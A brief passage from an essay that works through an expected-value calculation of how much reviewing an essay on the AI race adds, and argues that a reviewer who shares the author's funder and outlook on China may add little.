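0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 40,

twice as much as without review. A reviewer no better than a coin toss would cut the value to 10. A colleague with the same funder and the same view of China might do little better than that on an essay about the AI race, however carefully they checked the arithmetic.
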